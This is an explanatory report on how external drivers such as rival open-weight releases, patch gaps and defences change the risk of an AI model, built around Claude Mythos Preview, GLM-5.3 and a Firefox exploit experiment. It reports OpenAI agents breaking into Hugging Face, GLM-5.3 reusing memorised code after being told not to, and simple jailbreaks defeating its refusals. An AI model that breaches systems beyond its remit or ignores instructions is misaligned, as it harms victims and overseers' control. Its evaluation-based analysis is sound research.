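# Why risk assessments of a single AI model miss shocks from the surrounding ecosystem

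## What a single-model risk assessment measures and what it takes for granted

A risk assessment of an AI model is a judgement of how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The developer normally makes it before releasing the model, sometimes with help from outside testers. Most of the evidence comes from model evaluations, which test, under fixed conditions, what a model can do or tends to do. The assessment covers a single model at a particular point in time.

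After release, the model becomes part of an ecosystem of other models, tools, hardware, prices, users and defences, which keeps changing even when the model does not. An external driver is a change outside the assessed model that alters the risk it poses or the value of restricting it. For example, a rival may publish an equally capable model, or the price of computing may fall. External drivers can also lower the risk, as when software makers fix flaws that attackers were exploiting.

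How much a developer can do about an external driver depends partly on how it releases the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a host's, so the developer can still add filters or ban accounts months after release. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them privately and modify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

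### From capability test to release decision

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical practice at leading companies as testing whether a model's capabilities exceed a threshold and adding protections if they do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a detailed example. Fable and Mythos have the same trained parameters but different sets of safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.

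For chemical and biological weapons, the company first tested what the model can do. Much of this testing used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden the model's capabilities. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. No specialist has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading expert. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would pass gene-synthesis companies' screening of orders and still assemble into a virus. It met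 all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten.

Separate tests of the safeguards check whether the filters catch what they should and whether a determined tester can get round them. Both staff and outsiders tried to get round Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical "jailbreak" (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards).

The company then compared the results with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Out of caution, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged the model short of CB-2 because its original ideas were weak,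 its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company then made Fable 5.1 available to everyone, with filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and limited Mythos 5.1, which has some of those filters relaxed, to vetted users. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk under CB-1 as "low, but still not negligible".

Several of these steps depend on conditions in the summer of 2026. On the specialists' scale, zero means help no better than textbooks or a simple web search, so the model's rating would stay the same even if a dozen free models offered equal help. The DNA result applies to particular screening methods, and the same fragments might do better or worse against others. The finding of low remaining risk assumes that people use the model through the company's filters, which is why the safeguards include protection against theft of the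 model's parameters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models at once, and the company planned to issue a new one every three to six months. The report distinguishes between marginal risk, which here means the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers, and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. Its scope is much wider than a system card's, but its subject is still one company's activities.

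### The missing operating environment

Other branches of engineering include the setting in the assessment from the start. Their main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The paper quotes a definition from a UK defence standard that requires safety "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". For a self-driving car, that environment includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025).

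Safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly do not specify an operating environment. Habli and colleagues found that they examine capability in isolation from any specific deployment. The omission is practical, because a general-purpose model has no single setting in which it is used. The safety cases still depend on the environment, but they treat it as a list of assumptions.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) states its assumptions explicitly. It estimates the yearly risk that novices will use an AI assistant to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The estimate combines the expected number of attempts with the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the time spent on it, with and without the assistant. Two of its assumptions are that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly, and that the assistant affects risk only through the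 time an attempt requires. The estimate therefore excludes the possibility that a better assistant, cheaper laboratory equipment or a busy online forum would lead more people to try. These assumptions may be reasonable for a year, but testing the assistant would not show whether they still held.

### Counting attacks

A short formula separates what the model contributes from what its surroundings contribute:

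expected successful attacks = (people able to use the capability) × (share who try) × (chance of success, given the model, tools and defences)

Suppose a closed model has a capability that 1,000 people can use. In a year, 1% of them try to misuse it, and 2% of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. If access then widens to 20,000 people, perhaps because a host starts offering the model cheaply and without checks, the expected number rises to 4 a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 18% to about 98%. Repeating the model evaluation would still give the same score.

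| Invented situation | People able | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Access widens | 20,000 | 1% | 2% | 4 |
| Access widens, but the 19,000 newcomers are a tenth as likely to succeed | 20,000 | 1% | 2% for the first 1,000, 0.2% for the rest | 0.58 |
| Access widens and defences improve | 20,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

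The three factors tend to change together. Wider access usually brings in people with less skill, so multiplying the old rates by the new headcount overstates the effect. The row with the newcomers corrects for this, and its risk still almost triples. In the bottom row, better defences cancel the whole increase, again without any change to the model.

Published risk models have the same skeleton and add severity. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) brings in the form of release as well. Its equation amounts to

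E[H] = Σ (s × q × N₀ × P × H)

where E[H] is the expected harm and the sum runs over the different routes to harm. N₀ is the baseline number of opportunities for attack, q the additional volume of attacks that AI makes possible relative to that baseline, P the chance of success and H the harm per successful attack. The weight s stands for how far a given form of release exposes each route, so one and the same model can have different expected harm as a closed and as an open-weight release.

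These quantities are uncertain. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how each factor in one of nine attack scenarios would change as AI systems did better on hacking benchmarks, and used language models as simulated experts for the other eight. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Part of this disagreement arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no upper limit. But the number of attackers and the amount of damage are also what model evaluations measure least. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their mapping from benchmark scores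 to risk is also static by design. It can account for improvements in AI, but if defences changed without affecting the scores, the estimated risk would stay the same until someone re-estimated the factors.

Some evidence shows how strongly outside conditions can affect attackers' use of AI. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides the influences on how often attackers use an AI capability into internal ones, which benchmarks measure, and external ones: cost savings, the chance to attack many targets at once, ease of use, and the ability to evade existing defences. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, seemed to meet all four external conditions once language models could write fluent email. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.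 The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away internet domain names. The closure of this one free service had a more visible effect on the group's count than the arrival of chatbots. These figures are early, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption might explain them. By December 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite cases from that year in which AI had given attackers meaningful help.

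### Four dimensions of risk

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework groups the same considerations under four headings and covers accidents as well as attacks. One heading, deployment environment, includes the field of use, the users, the regulation, the infrastructure the model depends on and the oversight available. Tse and colleagues write that changes in this environment can significantly alter a model's risk "even if its capabilities remain the same".

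A threat source is anyone or anything that could trigger the harm, such as a malicious user, a misaligned model or a botched integration. For open-weight models, the framework ranks possible actors from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams to groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. Actors at one rank can make misuse easier for those at another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

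Enabling capability means what the model can do without additional safeguards, especially any ability the harm could not happen without. For an open-weight model, the framework defines this as the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model through further training. Finally, societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It includes compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders, better cybersecurity, and public education about misinformation.

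Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues point out that the same capability can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how resilient the society is at the time. Of the four factors, a model evaluation directly measures only capability. The framework's weakness is that it requires a holistic judgement but provides no scale, so two reviewers who disagree about resilience have no agreed way to settle it.

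### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument that safety lies largely outside the model. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) also uses phishing as an example. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which is not in the model's input, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly in the systems that attacks must get through, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, and that developers should test models mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also say that testing and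 training models for safety is not useless.

*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) extends the point to harm without an attacker. One of its examples is a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. This happened because the tool had absorbed the bias of past decisions and its users did not supervise it.

In these arguments, context mostly means the setting, because the same output is harmless in one place and harmful in another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, also considers time. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so it is meaningless to call a single valve safe without reference to the plant around it. Many accidents, she argues, come from what she calls, after the accident researcher Jacques Leplat, asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the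 parts that depend on it, including the controls, do not change with it. Her example is the implanted pacemaker. The original safety analysis assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, the analysis no longer held, although nobody had made an error in it.

A released AI model is in much the same position as the pacemaker, except that its developer may not know who the new patients are. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI, recommends defining the assessed system broadly enough to include the accident conditions that developers can partly control. It concedes that developers typically will not control all of these conditions.

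### Why model tests remain necessary

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The formula supports him, because a model that contributes nothing to an attack under any conditions adds no successes, however many people have it and however weak the defences are. A model's capability therefore limits how much it can add to attacks in any setting, and only tests of the model can establish that limit.

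This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because the download doesn't include protections outside the parameters. Tse and colleagues rate removing hazardous material from training data among the most durable defences available, because no later user can reactivate something the model never learned. But they note that a filtered model can still work with dangerous information supplied through a search tool or a document.

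The limit on what a model can do therefore depends partly on what people connect to it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly point out that, in hacking tests, the software evaluators build around a model is one arrangement among many, and attackers may come up with a better one. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers came close to the most that anyone could get out of the model, including with tools developed after the test. A high score does not establish that attacks will follow, since that also depends on people, costs and defences.

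## Claude Mythos Preview was withheld, and GLM-5.3 was released for download

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at attacking software to sell to everyone. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that scored close to Mythos Preview on some of the same tests. Mythos Preview had not changed, but much of the capability Anthropic was withholding had become available elsewhere.

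The tests in this case measure two skills: finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider could abuse. An exploit is the code or input that abuses it, for example to run the attacker's own instructions on someone else's computer. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats the two skills separately because a successful attack needs both.

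### Anthropic's reasons for the restriction

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in important software.

Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of the primary motivations for its limited release, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits, even in simulations with most defences switched off. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a usable building block, such as a way to read protected memory, and join several of these into a complete attack. Anthropic's evidence in April was mostly qualitative because no public benchmark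 for exploits was hard enough. Its staff had instead set the model to search for unknown flaws and then attack them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

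In April, Anthropic wrote that capabilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Lambert, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the limited release was meant to give defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models.

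Here Anthropic treated an external driver as nearly certain, which assessments don't usually do. The restriction would help only until other developers caught up, and only if defenders made repairs in the meantime. Anthropic controlled neither, but it did forecast when others would catch up. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

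### GPT-5.5 in the same month

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. In a later comparison of open and closed models, AISI counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

How close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview depends on the test and on the version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal version. Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April, but some of the published comparisons used the early one. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hides any difference.

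Two harder benchmarks distinguished the models better. ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, since repaired, in widely used software. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorised code. According to the *ExploitGym* paper, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. In the standard set-up of the other benchmark, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities, and no other model tested there reached it on any. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The 90% ranges, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap.

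GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, but it had about three quarters as many successes on ExploitGym. How long the head start lasted now depended on OpenAI's access rules as well as Anthropic's. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) put it ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

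Sceptics noted that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. This counts against the most dramatic predictions for Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence about a downloadable model, because OpenAI could monitor how customers used GPT-5.5 and close their accounts.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. The company warned that because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, it would withhold the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

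The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's wording echoed Project Glasswing. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. He saw it as a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner has ties to Z.ai through Concordia AI, which wrote its framework for open-weight models with the company.

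Both companies gave defenders early access, but Z.ai did so for two weeks and then released the 320-billion-parameter model for download, which it could not reverse. The model's MIT licence lets people use and modify it with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the standing practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

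The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems work outside the model's parameters, so only the training is certain to come with the download.

GLM-5.3's weights came out about twenty weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about three months before the start of the range Cheng and colleagues had forecast. The release beat their forecast only if GLM-5.3 counts as a Mythos-level model.

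### Anthropic's comparison of 29 September

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview a month after the release. Their main test was ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other applications. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it only has to write an exploit. Software then checks how far the exploit gets on a ranked list of 16 abilities, the last of which is running any code inside V8. Cheng and colleagues compare that to taking control of an entire browser tab. The software repeats the checks under different memory layouts, so an exploit with a hard-coded memory address fails.

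GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco's (2026) summary in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than half the time, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better at this task. The success rate per attempt also understates what a patient attacker could do, since one success is enough and someone with a private copy can keep trying.

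The second test used 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically searches open-source software for bugs. Success meant fully hijacking a program's control flow, so that the attacker decides which instructions it runs next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June, never succeeded. The two newer models had few successes, so their percentages are weak evidence of which is better. GLM-5.2's failure is more informative, because it suggests that Z.ai gained the ability within one model generation, over about two months. Japan's AI Safety Institute also later reported, on 30 October, that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

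In a third exercise, which was closer to real work, an expert guided GLM-5.3 for less than an hour in total over one day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is a single case and the model had expert guidance, but the exercise included both finding and exploiting flaws, and the answers could not have been in the training data.

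Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of the techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The simulation measured whether the model would go along with a malicious request. As Blanco notes, it did not run any code, so it cannot show how often the resulting attack would have worked.

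Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival. Evidence that the rival is dangerous and that Claude's safeguards hold also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But other testers broadly agree with the findings on capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though it placed the model about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai itself had said the model was risky enough to delay. The finding on safeguards has less outside support, although GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks set by Irregular, a security research firm.

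### A gap that varies with the test

The scores Z.ai published in August put GLM-5.3 further behind in developing exploits than Anthropic's scores do, which is the opposite of what one would expect from rival companies.

| Test | What it counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws that the model can trigger | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench | Overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
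| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Working exploits | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench | Attempts ending in a complete exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| OSS-Fuzz tasks | Attempts that take control of the program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test | Irregular |

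The Z.ai figures, from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic called Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber tasks, so the newer model probably does not explain the whole difference. The scoring and set-up also differ. ExploitBench normally gives credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a single run of ExploitGym on 869 of its 898 tasks, with time limits adjusted for each model's speed.

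Irregular's test, CyScenarioBench, requires more than an exploit. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents, and in each one the model has to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

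AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on this benchmark. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, so its average could be at most 3/13, or 23%, if each scenario had the same number of runs. The scenarios may have changed between the Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 assessments. If they did not, GLM-5.3 was nearly level with Mythos Preview at building an exploit but clearly behind at carrying out an entire attack.

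Irregular also found a problem with a separate set of tests, in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen much of the original code in training. Code that it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, though in some of these it only confirmed what the model had already found. The model repeatedly used memorised code even when Irregular explicitly banned it. Closed models had also relied on memorised code, and cutting off internet access does not prevent this.

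The same familiarity would help an attacker who targets well-known open-source software, but not one who targets a company's private code. A high score on public code may therefore overstate the danger to private systems. Benchmarks made of old, repaired vulnerabilities may have a similar weakness, because the training data could include some of the published exploits. Irregular and Anthropic also used simulated or isolated targets, while a real intruder has to deal with people who notice and respond.

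### The October disclosures

In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster". The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested this and similar predictions about Mythos-level models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, wrote on 6 October that GLM-5.3 had by all measures crossed the capability threshold associated with Mythos, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk. He also argued that people who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

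Blanco reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date, but added that an attack can happen without anyone connecting it to a particular model. Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. Five or six weeks is also a short time for damage to become visible, because attackers have to learn to use a new tool and choose targets, and victims may take months to notice an intrusion.

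A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some observers called "Black October", followed later in October. The vulnerabilities included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that security incident responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. By 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were asking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong about open-weight models.

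On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his earlier argument but was "nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for the forced and expensive change he expected in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly described a new era of instability. But he did not accept the prediction of disaster. In his view the chaos had so far reached only organisations that run large digital products, and finding an exploit was one of several steps in an attack. He also thought cryptocurrency was a poor indicator of new harm because that industry has a long history of thefts.

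### Capability in circulation and attributed attacks

The October events are much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 than about AI and cybersecurity in general. A disclosure means that someone, often a defender, has found a flaw and made it public, so the number of disclosures goes up when defenders search harder, whatever attackers are doing. Epoch AI had already counted a steep rise in serious vulnerabilities in April and May, when Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview and nobody could download GLM-5.3. Lambert describes October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise, but he does not trace PHP2Shell, the GitLab flaw or the Binance theft to any particular model.

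There is better evidence that GLM-5.3 increased the capability in circulation. Several testers found that it could build exploits that earlier open-weight models could not, and anyone can now run it without supervision. This raises the number of people able to use the capability, which is one term in the formula for expected attacks. How many of them try and how often they succeed against defended systems remain unknown.

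Attacks with a downloaded model are also harder to detect than attacks with a closed one. Lambert observed that public reports attribute most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. Attackers may have preferred closed models because they were stronger and easy to use. But Anthropic and OpenAI can also examine their customers' activity and publish what they find, while Z.ai cannot see what happens on a private copy of GLM-5.3. Equally common misuse would therefore produce far fewer reports for GLM-5.3 than for a closed model, so the lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that few occurred.

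Defenders also gained from these models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to contain the attack, as Shen reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). An open-weight model is particularly useful to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI have not approved for their restricted models. For example, a small software project can run it on private code without applying for access.

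A commentary in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments put less weight on strict guardrails and export bans, and more on securing public and private systems. GLM-5.3's release supports the first part of this argument, since Anthropic's restriction kept a comparable exploit-building ability out of general circulation for less than five months. The restriction may still have helped defenders. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and people with GLM-5.3 cannot exploit any that software makers repaired and users patched before late August.

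## Published security fixes and the Firefox experiment

A security fix protects people only after they install it. With open-source software such as the Firefox browser, outsiders can often read the fix before then, because developers add it to a public repository first and ship it to users in a later update. The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. Its length depends on the habits of software makers and users, so it is an external driver of the risk from any AI model that can turn fixes into attacks.

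### Why a fix can help an attacker

Someone who compares the old code with the new can see what changed and work back to the flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tries to make this harder by labeling security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla also restricts access to its bug reports until most users have updated. But anyone can still read the changed code.

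For years software makers could tolerate this, because few people could turn a fix into an exploit and the work was slow. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from Anthropic, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. Of 25 vulnerabilities that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. The Firefox fixes in the Anthropic study were public for a median of 19 days before release, so a typical attacker working at those speeds would have been too late. Xiao and colleagues write that monthly updates and rollouts lasting several weeks were "built on the assumption that weaponizing a patch takes expert-weeks". This is an example of what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, because the attackers' tools changed while the release schedule stayed the same.

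In June 2026 the same study showed how much weaker the assumption had become. Claude Mythos Preview received 18 Firefox fixes and wrote working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, and Mozilla had needed another 18 days to release the version containing that fix. The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which is an easier target than the whole browser. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so the model had to work from compiled programs, but it still built complete attacks from eight of 21 fixes, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrates these ratings to human researchers.

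### Six versions of Firefox

In June very few people could use Mythos Preview. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download in August, Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model could do similar work against the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information public on the day Mozilla released that version. Epoch AI told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and, as KIberblick reports, gave it no further help. The model had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that, once opened, could read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without any further action by the visitor.

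GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of attacking one more version once the set-up exists. A criminal starting from nothing would pay more for the first exploit, but could then presumably reuse much of the work on the next version.

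Published fixes alone were not always enough. Firefox runs the content of web pages in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a full compromise requires one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second one that nobody had published. According to KIberblick, the model found this second flaw from scratch in every attempt. The experiment therefore measured two skills together, exploiting published fixes and discovering new flaws, and cannot isolate the patch gap's contribution.

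Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or a stronger open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored high on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses old, identified flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the same skill was not enough against the current version of the whole browser.

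No provider's safeguards intervened, including those on Z.ai's own service. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, but Ament and colleagues say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. This suggests that Z.ai's screening of risky requests did little to stop a customer with a plausible story, even one who used Z.ai's service instead of downloading the model.

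Lambert notes that an attacker with a working exploit also has to set up a website and get people to visit it before they can use the exploit to commit a crime.

### The same model under different update schedules

Suppose an attacker starts work on the day a fix becomes public. The period in which the finished exploit is useful against a particular user is then

days of exposure = (days until the user has the update) − (days needed to build the exploit)

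or zero if the result is negative. The table applies this to three update speeds. The 19 days match the median gap in Anthropic's study, and the two exploit times on the right match the limit and the fastest attempt in Epoch AI's experiment.

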